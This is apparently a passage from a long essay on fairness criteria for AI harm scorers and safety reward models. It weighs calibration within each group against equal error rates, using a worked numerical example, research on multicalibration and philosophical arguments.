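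In the running example, balancing the harmless texts this way would mean raising the B average from 0.033 to 0.129, which is impossible. If the scorer withheld every real score, all B texts would score 0.10, and their harmless average cannot go higher without breaking calibration. With a better scorer, for which y = 0.8, the harmless A texts average 0.086, which is below this limit, so the method works. But the scorer must give 82% of the B texts the uninformative score of 0.10, which lowers the average for harmful B texts from 0.80 to 0.23.

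Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. For heart disease, equalizing a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates between middle-aged and older patients required little change. For income, they could equalize false negatives between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. For COMPAS, they could not equalize false positives, for the same reason as in the example.

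"On Fairness and Calibration" raises two objections to its own method. The method equalizes errors only by making predictions worse for one group, and chance determines who in that group gets the worse predictions. The paper suggests that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better in practice. In the COMPAS case, it favors improving the predictions for Black defendants with more data or better features.

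### How much room a tolerance leaves

In practice, few developers need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate theorem, for scores that meet each of the three conditions to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of harmful texts is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. The base rates in the running example differ by 0.2, which is more than f(ε), so harmful texts would need an average score of at least 0.895. For a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is 0.32, which is larger than the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer restricts the scorer.

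Matsui Smola and Smola replace this loose bound with an exact equation. Let m be a group's base rate minus its average score, so that m is zero for a calibrated score. Then

(p_A − p_B)(1 − y_A + x_A) = (m_A − m_B) + p_B(y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B)(x_A − x_B)

The left side is the difference in base rates multiplied by a measure of the scorer's error on A texts. The right side adds up the departures from calibration, balance for harmful texts and balance for harmless texts. For the calibrated scorer with y = 0.7, the left side is 0.2 × 0.429 = 0.086, and the departure from balance for harmless texts accounts for all of it (0.9 × 0.095). A fairly inaccurate scorer can therefore meet small tolerances on the right if the base rates are close, but not if they are far apart.

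Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorem is much less restrictive than people usually assume if the metrics only need to be approximately equal. They required the positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate and false negative rate of two groups to match within a set margin, and counted the feasible combinations on a grid with steps of one percentage point. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, many combinations were feasible as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. More combinations were feasible when base rates were near 50% and when the PPV was high.

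The running example just fits within a 5-point margin. If the FNR stays at 0.2 and the PPV is 0.825 for group A and 0.775 for group B, the false positive rates are 7.3% and 2.6%, or 4.7 points apart. But the scorer still flags harmless A texts 2.8 times as often as harmless B texts. A margin in percentage points allows large relative differences when the rates are low, and a developer would want a safety reward model to have low false positive rates.

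Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, with 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute. In 29, they found at least one selection of records that met all three conditions. In one of the three failures, the outcome was a result in a Ukrainian school-leaving exam in German, and the base rates of 27% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones were close to those of the running example. In this search, 30% of the selected records had to be errors. If 30% of the flags in the running example were wrong and the FNR stayed at 0.2, a 5-point difference in PPV would still leave the false positive rates 8.7 points apart.

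These searches used the true outcomes to pick the records, so they show that a fair selection exists, but not that a model can learn to make it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes one attempt, by Hsu and colleagues (2022), which adjusts a model's outputs after training to approximately satisfy several criteria.

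Calibration and equal error rates can also become harder to satisfy together when an auditor compares narrower groups. If the auditor splits texts that mention Muslims into those that mention Muslim women and those that mention Muslim men, one part has a base rate at least as high as the whole, and the other has one at least as low. The largest difference in base rates between groups therefore stays the same or grows.

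### How accuracy shrinks the gap

A more accurate scorer has less error to distribute between the groups. The table shows the running example for calibrated scorers of increasing accuracy, with the same y for both groups:

| Average score of harmful texts (y) | Harmless A texts | Harmless B texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.214 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| 0.70 | 0.129 | 0.033 | 0.095 |
| 0.80 | 0.086 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
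| 0.90 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − y, but the ratio stays at 3.9 until the scorer is perfect. The conflict therefore still matters at y = 0.95 only if an extra penalty of 0.016 is large enough to affect the policy.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive a total for the conflict. They assume that the score is calibrated over all texts together, though not necessarily within each group. A weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the imbalance between groups then equals

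mean squared error × [P(A | harmful) − P(A | harmless)]

The mean squared error is the average of (S − Y)², and the bracket is the share of harmful texts that mention group A minus the share of harmless texts that do. In the running example, 300 of the 400 harmful texts and 700 of the 1,600 harmless texts mention group A, so the bracket is 0.75 − 0.4375 = 0.3125. For the scorer with y = 0.7, the mean squared error is 0.06 and the total is about 0.019. For the scorer with y = 0.9, both are a third as large.

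Elzayn and Goldin call this total the unfairness budget. If a fairness adjustment preserves overall calibration and accuracy, it can only move unfairness from one criterion to another. If it lowers accuracy, the total grows. In their COMPAS experiments, methods from two standard fairness toolkits tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and they also raised the total.

But the terms of the sum can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If scores are too high for harmless A texts and too low for harmful A texts, the total could be small even though both errors remain.

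### When the premises hold for text

Base rates differ in real collections of text. In Borkan and colleagues' dataset of online comments, the base rate of toxicity was nearly twice as high for comments mentioning gay or lesbian people as for comments mentioning men. Suppose a scorer is calibrated to the dataset's toxicity labels and gives toxic comments the same average score in both groups. Non-toxic comments mentioning gay or lesbian people would then score 2.2 times as high, on average, as non-toxic comments mentioning men.

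A base rate describes a sample of texts, and the developer often chooses the sample. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any collection of labelled items. Suppose the developer adds 2,000 harmless A texts of the same kind as the existing 700. Group A now has 300 harmful texts out of 3,000, so its base rate is 10%, the same as group B's. The scorer's error rates have not changed, but it is no longer calibrated. Among A texts with a score of 0.2, there used to be 80 harmless texts for every 20 harmful ones. Now there are about 309, so only about 6% of the A texts with that score are harmful. If the developer recalibrates the score on the new sample, the theorem no longer rules out equal averages.

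Tests built from identical templates, such as Wang and Song's, have equal base rates across groups by design. An imperfect scorer could meet all three conditions on such a test, so base rates cannot explain a gap between groups there. The same scorer might still be unable to meet them on natural text, where base rates can differ. A score calibrated on Wang and Song's templates, 77% of which are hateful, would also be far too high for ordinary chatbot responses.

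The most relevant sample for a safety reward model is the policy's own responses, and training makes harmful responses rarer in that sample. A scorer that is calibrated for each group at the start of training may not be calibrated at the end, and the conflict between calibration and equal error rates can also grow or shrink.

The theorem also takes the labels as given. If raters mistake harmless texts that mention group A for harmful ones, the measured base rate for group A is too high, and a score calibrated to those labels is also too high on average for that group.

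Calibration and equal error rates need not conflict when a preference model predicts which of two responses is preferred. If the responses in each pair appear in random order, the first response is the preferred one half the time in every group, so the base rate is always 50%. A model can then be calibrated and equally accurate for every group without being perfect. The conflict returns once a developer converts the model's raw scores into probabilities of harm.

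The theorem assumes that a text is either harmful or harmless, but some developers grade harm by severity. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which a graded outcome removes the conflict. In a version adapted to harm, severity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer can tell only whether it is above or below 0.5. It gives the more severe half a score of 0.75 and the milder half 0.25. Group A accounts for 90% of the texts in the severe half and 10% of those in the mild half, but within each half its share does not depend on severity. In both groups, the average severity of texts with a given score equals that score, and texts of equal severity always receive the same score. The scorer is therefore calibrated and balanced, even though it is imprecise and group A's texts are more severe on average.

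Calibration and equal error rates can both hold in Elzayn and Goldin's example, but this depends on the group being linked to severity only through the distinction that the scorer can see. They prove that the impossibility returns when group A's share of the texts never falls (or never rises) as severity rises, and the average score never changes by more than severity does. Their example meets the first condition but not the second, because its score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 when severity passes 0.5. A scorer whose output rises gradually with severity would usually meet the second condition.

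## The case for calibration within each group

A developer who cannot have both calibration and equal error rates has to choose. The argument for calibration starts from what the harm score is for. In the simplest safety reward, the policy earns

helpfulness − λ × harm score

The weight λ is the number of points of helpfulness the developer would give up to avoid one harmful response. If the harm score is the true probability of harm, the reward is the response's expected value, which is its helpfulness minus the expected penalty for harm. A score calibrated within groups makes that penalty correct on average in each group.

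Suppose the developer sets λ to 10, so that avoiding one harmful response is worth 10 points of helpfulness. Suppose also that among responses with a score of 0.2, those about group A are harmful 10% of the time and those about group B 30% of the time. Each response loses 2 points, so the policy gives up 20 points of helpfulness per harmful response avoided for group A, but only about 7 for group B.

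Equalizing the scores of harmless texts creates the same problem. The balanced scorer from the previous section gives A texts an average score of 0.28 for a 30% risk and B texts 0.16 for a 10% risk. The penalty per harmful response is then 9.3 points for group A and 16 for group B. If the harmful texts about group A are mostly attacks on its members, those members get less protection than the developer intended.

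### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that calibration is the only standard statistical criterion that fairness could require. His argument rests on a thought experiment in which each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. A predictor uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could do better.

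Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average score, tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| Average score, heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |

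Both error rates and the average scores differ between the rooms. Unequal base rates cannot explain this, because half the people in each room get heads. Ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists fail here. The eleventh, calibration within each group, holds however the coins are distributed, because each score is the coin's actual chance of landing heads. One fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it, and Hedden sees nothing unfair in this predictor.

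Hedden gives the same reason for calibration as Kleinberg and colleagues: a score should not mean different things in different groups. Hedden notes that fairness may require only that a score correspond to the same probability in every group, even if the score does not equal that probability. A score used in a reward must also equal the probability. If 0.2 meant a 10% risk and 0.4 a 30% risk in every group, the groups would be treated equally, but with λ = 10 the penalty per expected harm would be 20 points at the lower score and about 13 at the higher one.

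### One standard, different error rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness. In one example, where the groups are two sections of a course, a student in the section with the higher false positive rate has no reason to want a transfer, because the grader would judge the same work by the same standard in the other section. Miscalibration does affect how people are treated, because it amounts to using different thresholds for different groups. If a filter blocks texts that score 0.5 or more, and scores are calibrated for A texts but run 10 percentage points below the true risk for B texts, the filter blocks A texts from a risk of 50% and B texts only from a risk of 60%.

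Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain why one threshold produces different error rates. The cases near the threshold show how strict or lenient a decision rule is, but an error rate averages over all cases, including those far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the thought experiment, most people in room A have coins clearly on one side of 0.5, while everyone in room B has a coin close to 0.5. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap in error rates reflects how risk is spread within each group more than the quality of the decisions.

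For example, suppose a filter flags 35 of the 700 harmless A texts, a false positive rate of 5%. Someone then adds 700 greetings that mention group A, and the scorer correctly gives them scores near 0. The rate falls to 2.5%, although the filter has not changed.

However, calibration also depends on the sample. In the previous section, adding 2,000 harmless A texts broke calibration but didn't change the error rates, because the new texts had the same spread of scores as the old harmless ones. Adding the greetings changes the error rates but keeps calibration roughly the same, because their scores already match their risk. Which criterion is more stable depends on how the mix of texts changes, and this weakens Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for calibration.

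The thought experiment also leaves out much of what makes unequal error rates suspicious. Hedden acknowledges that the rooms, unlike race, have no history of oppression and don't influence which coins people get. He also acknowledges that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness even if they are not unfair in themselves. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply to Hedden, which holds that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints.

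Nobody can predict a coin toss better than the coin's label does, but most of a scorer's uncertainty about a text comes from the scorer's own limits, and a better scorer could often tell a threat from a joke. Unequal error rates are therefore a reason to check whether the scorer is less certain about texts that mention one group, which the developer may be able to fix with more data.

Hedden's argument concerns predictions, and he says little about how people should use them. A fair predictor can have bad effects, which Hedden prefers to correct outside the predictor, for example by using different thresholds for different groups. The equivalent for a safety reward is to keep the score calibrated and choose a different λ for some texts. This separates the estimate of harm from the decision about how heavily to penalize it, and makes that decision visible.

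### A calibrated score can ignore the text

A scorer that gives each text its group's base rate is calibrated, as noted in the first section. In the running example, it scores every group A text 0.3 and every group B text 0.1. A harmless remark that mentions group A therefore gets three times the penalty of one that mentions group B, and the policy can lower that penalty only by not mentioning group A.

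Hedden discusses a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin has a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. The only calibrated predictor gives each person the rate for their room. Hedden is inclined to accept this. It seems reasonable when nobody knows anything else about the coins, but a scorer can use the whole text.

A calibrated score can still waste information. Many scores can be calibrated on the same texts, which is why *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* can search among them for the most accurate one with the smallest gap in error rates. In a talk abstract in the blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel calls calibration generally desirable but says it "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

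Defenders of calibration can reply that the developer checked too few groups. Suppose the texts in the running example also differ in whether they contain an insult:

| | Texts | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, insult | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Group A, no insult | 700 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Group B, insult | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Group B, no insult | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |

The scorer is calibrated on A texts and on B texts, but not on texts with insults, since 80% of those that score 0.3 are harmful.

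### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires calibration on every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure a scorer's error on a group g as

K(g) = Σ P(S = v | g) × (v − P(Y = 1 | S = v, g))²

For each score v, the formula squares the gap between v and the actual share of harmful texts among the group's texts with that score. It then weights each squared gap by how common v is in the group and adds them up. K(g) is zero if the scorer is calibrated on g.

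A developer can correct a finished scorer without retraining it. One standard method needs a sample of labelled texts and repeats the following steps:

1. For every combination of a group and a score, multiply the squared gap by the share of all texts in that combination.
2. Find the combination with the largest product, and replace its score with the share of its texts that are harmful.
3. Stop once the error on every group is below a set limit.

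In the example, the A texts with insults have the largest product. They make up 15% of all texts and their gap is 0.5, so the product is 0.15 × 0.5² = 0.0375. Their score rises first, from 0.3 to 0.8. Next, the score of the B texts with insults rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The score of the A texts without insults then falls to 0.086, and that of the B texts without insults falls to 0.022.

Each correction lowers the mean squared error by exactly the product used to select it. Here the error falls from 0.15 to 0.069. This is an advantage over the method of Pleiss and colleagues, which equalizes errors by making some predictions worse.

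Harmless A texts now get an average score of 0.147, down from 0.3, and harmless B texts get 0.040, down from 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.107, but the ratio has risen from 3 to 3.7. Finer groups therefore reduce the coarse scorer's penalty on harmless mentions by making the scorer more accurate, but the impossibility theorem still applies.

The fewer harmful texts a group contains, the fewer false positives calibration allows in it. Dixon and colleagues' classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high score. If the developer adds a group for sentences in which people state their own sexual orientation, and nearly all of these are harmless, a calibrated scorer has to give them an average score near 0.

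### Recent uses of multicalibration

Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on a safety task in which the language model Qwen3-8B judged whether responses from BeaverTails were unsafe. The model's probabilities were the starting scores. They kept 4,680 of their 15,461 examples for evaluation. They corrected the scores on groups defined by the topic of the request, and then also on groups defined by fifteen yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it described a concrete way the response could cause harm.

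| | Mean squared error | Calibration error, average topic | Calibration error, worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Corrected on topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Corrected on topics and reasoning | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

The correction on topics removed most of the error, but the worst topic still has a squared calibration error of 0.068, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 26 percentage points between the score and the observed rate. Some of this gap may be noise, because a single topic contains few examples.

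Grouping answers by the model's reasoning exposes errors that cancel out within a topic. In a separate test on factual questions, Fedorova and colleagues looked at computer security answers that a predictor had given a 70–80% chance of being correct. Its average prediction was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the model's reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Similarly, a scorer could be calibrated overall on texts that mention Muslims while overestimating the harm in personal stories and underestimating it in political posts.

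All these corrections depend on the texts used to fit them. Fedorova and colleagues corrected a predictor on topics from one set of factual questions (PopQA) and applied it to another (MMLU). Its mean squared error was 0.432, compared with 0.233 for the uncorrected scores. This dependence matters for a safety reward model because the policy's responses change during training. However, Fedorova and colleagues did not use their scores as a reward, and their groups were not identity groups.

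Most methods also need a list of groups. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with a method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The developer specifies only features, such as age and country. The method trains decision trees to predict the outcome from these features and the current score, which lets the trees find regions where the score is wrong. It then corrects the score and repeats these steps until the error on held-out data stops falling.

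On 11 public datasets, mostly about topics like income, employment and credit, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error across a large set of automatically generated groups by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for the best alternative. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by an average of 54%, compared with 51% for a method that was given the list. In live tests at Meta, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling, a common method that calibrates scores over the whole population.

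Multicalibration is practical at scale, at least for models that work from tables of features. To use MCGrad for a harm scorer, the developer would have to supply features such as which identities a text mentions and its dialect.

### The limits of finer groups

Small groups are a problem for multicalibration. Under Fedorova and colleagues' definition, the error K(g) may be as large as the tolerance α divided by the group's share of all texts. In Dixon and colleagues' data, only 0.02% of comments contained the word "transgender". Keeping the typical gap for that group to 10 percentage points (a squared error of 0.01) would require a tolerance of 0.000002. A random sample of 100,000 comments would contain about 20 with the word, far too few to check calibration at each score, so the developer would have to collect more.

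There is also no natural place to stop adding groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises this as an objection to Hedden and Long, who hold that calibration ensures a score means the same thing for every group. In Hu's example, everyone has a risk score of 8 out of 10, and the score is calibrated for race and for age, because the outcome occurs for 80% of Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds alike. But the score is not calibrated for gender, because the outcome occurs for 92.5% of men and only 67.5% of women.

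Emily is white, female and 20. Her score means a probability of 80% among people of her race or age, 67.5% among people of her sex, and 70% among people who share all three traits. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Adding more groups does not fully solve it. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated on every possible group, because the cases that an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group.

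I think Hu's objection does more damage to the argument from fairness than to the argument from price.

A score that is calibrated for religion and for gender may still be wrong for texts about Muslim women, so calibration does not guarantee that each text gets the right score. The argument that the score acts as a penalty for harm needs only the average penalty to be right for the kinds of text the developer cares about. But calibration ensures this only for the groups on the developer's list, and it does not determine which groups should be listed.

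### What a preference model can be calibrated for

One argument for calibration within each group requires a score that estimates the probability of harm, but a preference model can be calibrated only for its predictions of which response people will choose.

Thies and colleagues tested this kind of calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. For each prompt, they converted a model's scores for four responses into the probability that each response is the best, and compared these probabilities with the correct answers. The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety prompts and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They reported results by task, so the results do not show whether the models are equally well calibrated for different identity groups. They left the effects on policy training to future work.

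Even a reward model that was perfectly calibrated to raters' choices would not score harm consistently. Suppose 95% of raters consider a polite answer less harmful than the same answer with a mild swear word. For another prompt, both answers are dangerous and one is much worse, but the difference is subtle and only 60% of raters identify the worse one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the calibrated score gap is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the swear word and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.4 for the dangerous answers. The policy would give up about seven times as much helpfulness to avoid the swear word as to avoid the more dangerous answer. The gap measures how reliably raters agree, not how much harm is at stake. If raters agree more readily about texts that mention one group, the gaps for that group will be larger.

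*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "calibrated reward" differently, for the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that a given response outscores. A response that outscores 90% of them gets 0.9. This puts every prompt on the same scale, so it removes any constant gap between prompts about different groups. But the result can't serve as a probability of harm, because it only ranks responses to the same prompt. Even if every response to a question about Islam is harmless, about half of them still score below 0.5.

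### Calibration to biased labels

Labelling errors also distort the penalty for harm. If raters wrongly label 70 of the 700 harmless A texts as harmful, a scorer that is calibrated to the labels gives A texts an average score of 0.37 instead of 0.30. With λ = 10, the policy's total penalty on A texts is then 12.3 points per truly harmful text instead of 10. The scorer would still appear perfectly calibrated in an audit that used the same labels.

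Long discusses the same problem in criminal justice, where the data record rearrests rather than reoffending. A risk score can be calibrated for rearrest and still overestimate reoffending in a group the police watch more closely.

Error-rate parity does not protect against this if the audit uses the same labels. The 70 mislabelled texts count as harmful, so a scorer that flags them appears correct.

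## The case for equal error rates

A scorer can be calibrated for every group and still penalize harmless texts about one group more than harmless texts about another. In the running example, a calibrated scorer's average penalty for harmless texts was 3.9 times as high for group A as for group B. Supporters of error-rate parity think this is wrong because a scorer should not penalize a harmless sentence like "Our mosque is holding a bake sale" more heavily just because other people write attacks on Muslims.

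### What a harmless text is owed

Hardt and colleagues allow scores to differ between groups only because the groups' true outcomes differ. If members of one group default on loans more often, a lender may reject more of them in total, but those who would repay must have the same chance of a loan as anyone else who would repay. A harm scorer may likewise give A texts a higher average score, since more of them are harmful, as long as harmless A texts score no higher than other harmless texts.

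When a calibrated scorer cannot tell harmless texts from harmful ones, much of the burden of its mistakes falls on harmless texts in the group with more harmful ones. Hardt and colleagues want to shift that burden to the decision maker, who can reduce the mistakes, for example by collecting better data. Without a rule requiring equal error rates, a company may not find it worthwhile to learn how to classify a small group well.

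The poster *Fair Equality of Chances* states the principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies different treatment should have the same expectation of a benefit, regardless of their group. If the true label justifies different treatment, the principle gives error-rate parity. If the decision justifies it and the true outcome counts as the benefit, the principle gives predictive parity, the counterpart of calibration for yes-or-no decisions. Both sides can therefore accept the principle and still disagree about what entitles a text to a low penalty. Supporters of error-rate parity hold that a harmless text is entitled to one even when the scorer has trouble recognizing that it is harmless.

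### Hellman on belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that predictive parity is not well suited to measuring fairness. Her reason is that a score with the same meaning in every group helps people decide what to believe, whereas fairness is mostly about what they do. Knowing exactly how likely it is that John punched Bill does not settle whether a court should rule against John. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is why criminal courts demand more certainty than civil ones.

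Societies weigh false positives and false negatives differently in different settings. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security does the opposite, searching many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. Hellman argues that within one setting, the balance should be the same for every group, so she compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In the COMPAS data, false positives outweighed false negatives for Black defendants, and the reverse was true for white defendants.

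Hellman accepts that an unequal ratio does not prove unfairness, because the ratio also depends on how risk is spread within each group. She treats it as a reason to investigate whether the data is biased or the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice. Her example of the second is a parole board that keeps people in prison longer because they were abused as children, which does predict reoffending. In much the same way, if many texts that mention gay people are harmful because bigots write them, a scorer that penalizes harmless mentions further harms the people those bigots attack.

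Hellman's measure can be equal across groups even when false positive rates differ. The filter in the earlier example flagged 60 harmless texts and missed 60 harmful ones in group A, and made 20 mistakes of each kind in group B. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is 1 to 1 in both groups, although the false positive rates are 8.6% and 2.2%. Hellman defines her measure as a ratio of rates, which would differ here (0.43 and 0.11), but Blackstone's ratio and her own worked example count people. Her argument gives developers a strong reason to investigate unequal errors, but a weaker reason to equalize false positive rates.

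### Why toxicity researchers measure false positives

Researchers who study toxicity classifiers have more practical reasons for wanting equal error rates. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, worry that websites mistakenly censor people from marginalized groups who write about their own identities. A false positive rate measures that mistake directly, as the chance that a site will remove a person's harmless post.

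Flag rates can differ between groups even when a classifier makes no errors, so comparing them does not show whether error rates are equal. In the online comments that Reichert and colleagues used, 14.9% of those mentioning an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest, so a perfect classifier would flag comments that mention an identity about twice as often. Borkan and colleagues chose measures that compare comments with known labels partly because these measures do not change when one group has a larger share of toxic comments.

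The errors were also mostly overestimates of toxicity. On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found that both versions of Perspective tended to score harmless comments about identity too high, especially for groups that people often attack online. Among the artificial sentences, few toxic ones scored low enough to be missed.

### How developers enforce parity

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) sort the methods by whether they change the data before training, the training itself, or the predictions afterwards. Adding harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues did, belongs to the first kind.

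The simplest adjustment after training is to give each group its own threshold. To equalize false positive rates in the running example, a developer raises the threshold for A texts, lowers it for B texts, or does both. *Fairness in machine learning* objects that this favours a stricter threshold for the group with the lower base rate, regardless of that group's interests.

Equalizing both error rates is harder than equalizing false positive rates alone. For each group, every threshold gives a false positive rate and a share of harmful texts caught, and plotting these pairs traces a curve. Equal false positive rates require only a point at the chosen rate on each curve, but equalizing both error rates requires a point that the curves share, and they may not meet anywhere useful. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. A group can have two thresholds, and the filter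 flags every text above the upper one, no text below the lower one, and a random share of those in between. This lets a group reach points below its curve, where the filter performs worse than it could. At each false positive rate, the group that the scorer handles worst therefore limits the share of harmful texts the filter can catch in every group.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much different fairness criteria would reduce a lender's profit. They imagined a lender who profits from a loan only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one threshold for everyone, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Giving non-defaulters of every race an equal chance of qualifying reduced the profit to 92.8%.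 Equalizing the rates for defaulters as well reduced it to 80.2%, because the lender could no longer benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers. Demographic parity reduced it the most, to 69.8%.

Few people defend random decisions. Pleiss and colleagues raised objections to their own random method, and *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) adds that no group would prefer the result, since group A gains nothing when the decisions about group B get worse. Small, Sokol and colleagues argue in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that discontinuous probabilities conflict with treating similar people alike. For example, a tiny difference in score at a random threshold can sharply change the chance of a flag.

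The third method builds parity into the training of the scorer. Choi and colleagues do this for preference models by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. An analogous loss for a harm scorer would be

loss = prediction error + μ × |average score of harmless A texts − average score of harmless B texts|

The weight μ rises while the gap exceeds a set tolerance, so training has to balance accuracy against parity. Choi and colleagues use predicted probabilities in their penalty because a small change to the model usually leaves its yes-or-no predictions the same, which gives the training algorithm no information about how to adjust the model.

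They first tested the method on US employment records. The largest gap in their equalized-odds measure averaged 0.112 for the ordinary model, 0.109 after they adjusted its thresholds, and 0.073 with the constraint, but results varied widely around these averages. Their definition of equalized odds sorts pairs of responses by whether the model ranked them correctly, not by whether a response is harmful. It therefore does not constrain the raw harm scores, and neither does their version of demographic parity.

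### Why thresholds do not work for a reward

A threshold turns a score into a decision without changing the score. If the reward is helpfulness minus λ times the harm score, moving the threshold for A texts from 0.5 to 0.8 does not affect the policy, because the threshold does not appear in the reward.

A developer could add a threshold to training by penalizing only flagged responses. But a response just below the threshold would then receive no penalty and one just above it would receive the full penalty, so the policy could learn to write responses that are almost bad enough to flag. Randomizing the threshold would not help much. Training optimizes the policy's average reward, so a 30% chance of a penalty of 1 has the same effect as a certain penalty of 0.3, apart from added noise.

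The score can also penalize a group in ways that don't show up at any sensible threshold. In Borkan and colleagues' test of TOXICITY@6, harmless sentences with the word "bisexual" got lower toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it 99% of the time, but higher scores than other harmless sentences 91% of the time.

For a reward, error-rate parity therefore becomes balance for harmless texts, which means that harmless texts get the same average score in every group. Pleiss and colleagues call this average the generalized false positive rate. It equals the ordinary false positive rate when a scorer outputs only 0 and 1.

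The easiest way to achieve balance is to shift the scores. The calibrated scorer from the running example gave harmless A texts an average of 0.129 and harmless B texts 0.033. With λ = 10, the average penalties are 1.29 and 0.33 points. Subtracting 0.095 from every A score equalizes the two averages, though some scores may fall below zero. But the average for harmful A texts also falls, from 0.70 to 0.605, so the average penalty for an attack on group A drops from 7 points to 6.05. And if every possible response to a prompt mentions group A, the shift raises every reward by the same amount and doesn't change the policy.

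### Protecting speech about a group or protecting the group

Lenient scoring makes it easier both to discuss a group and to attack it. The size of this trade-off depends on how well the scorer distinguishes discussion from attacks.

Suppose the filter's raw scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless A texts average 0 and harmful A texts average 2.21. A threshold of 1.37 then gives the same results as before, and raising it to 2.01 brings A's false positive rate down to B's 2.2%:

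| | Threshold 1.37 | Threshold 2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless A texts flagged, of 700 | 60 (8.6%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Harmful A texts missed, of 300 | 60 (20%) | 126 (42%) |

The change spares 44 harmless texts and lets through 66 more harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if wrongly flagging a harmless text is at least 1.5 times as bad as missing a harmful one. In calibrated probabilities, the filter previously flagged A texts with at least a 43% chance of harm, and now it flags only those with at least a 76% chance. Under the same assumptions about the curves, the threshold for B texts is still 37%. The new threshold also fails Hellman's test when we count texts, because the filter now misses about eight harmful texts for every harmless one it flags in group A, and still only one in group B.

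Supporters of parity can reply that leniency is the quickest way to equalize the rates, but not the only one. If the scorer improved until harmful A texts averaged 2.85 instead of 2.21, a threshold of 2.01 would miss only 20% of them. Hardt and colleagues want parity to encourage this kind of improvement. Hellman similarly recommends making algorithms more accurate by letting them use group membership, since the same evidence can mean different things in different groups. A scorer might learn, for instance, that a slur is usually hostile in one context and friendly in another.

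She also suggests making the mistakes less harmful. If a high risk score led to support instead of prison, unequal false positives would matter less. Similarly, a developer could have a slower, more careful judge review uncertain responses that mention a group before penalizing them.

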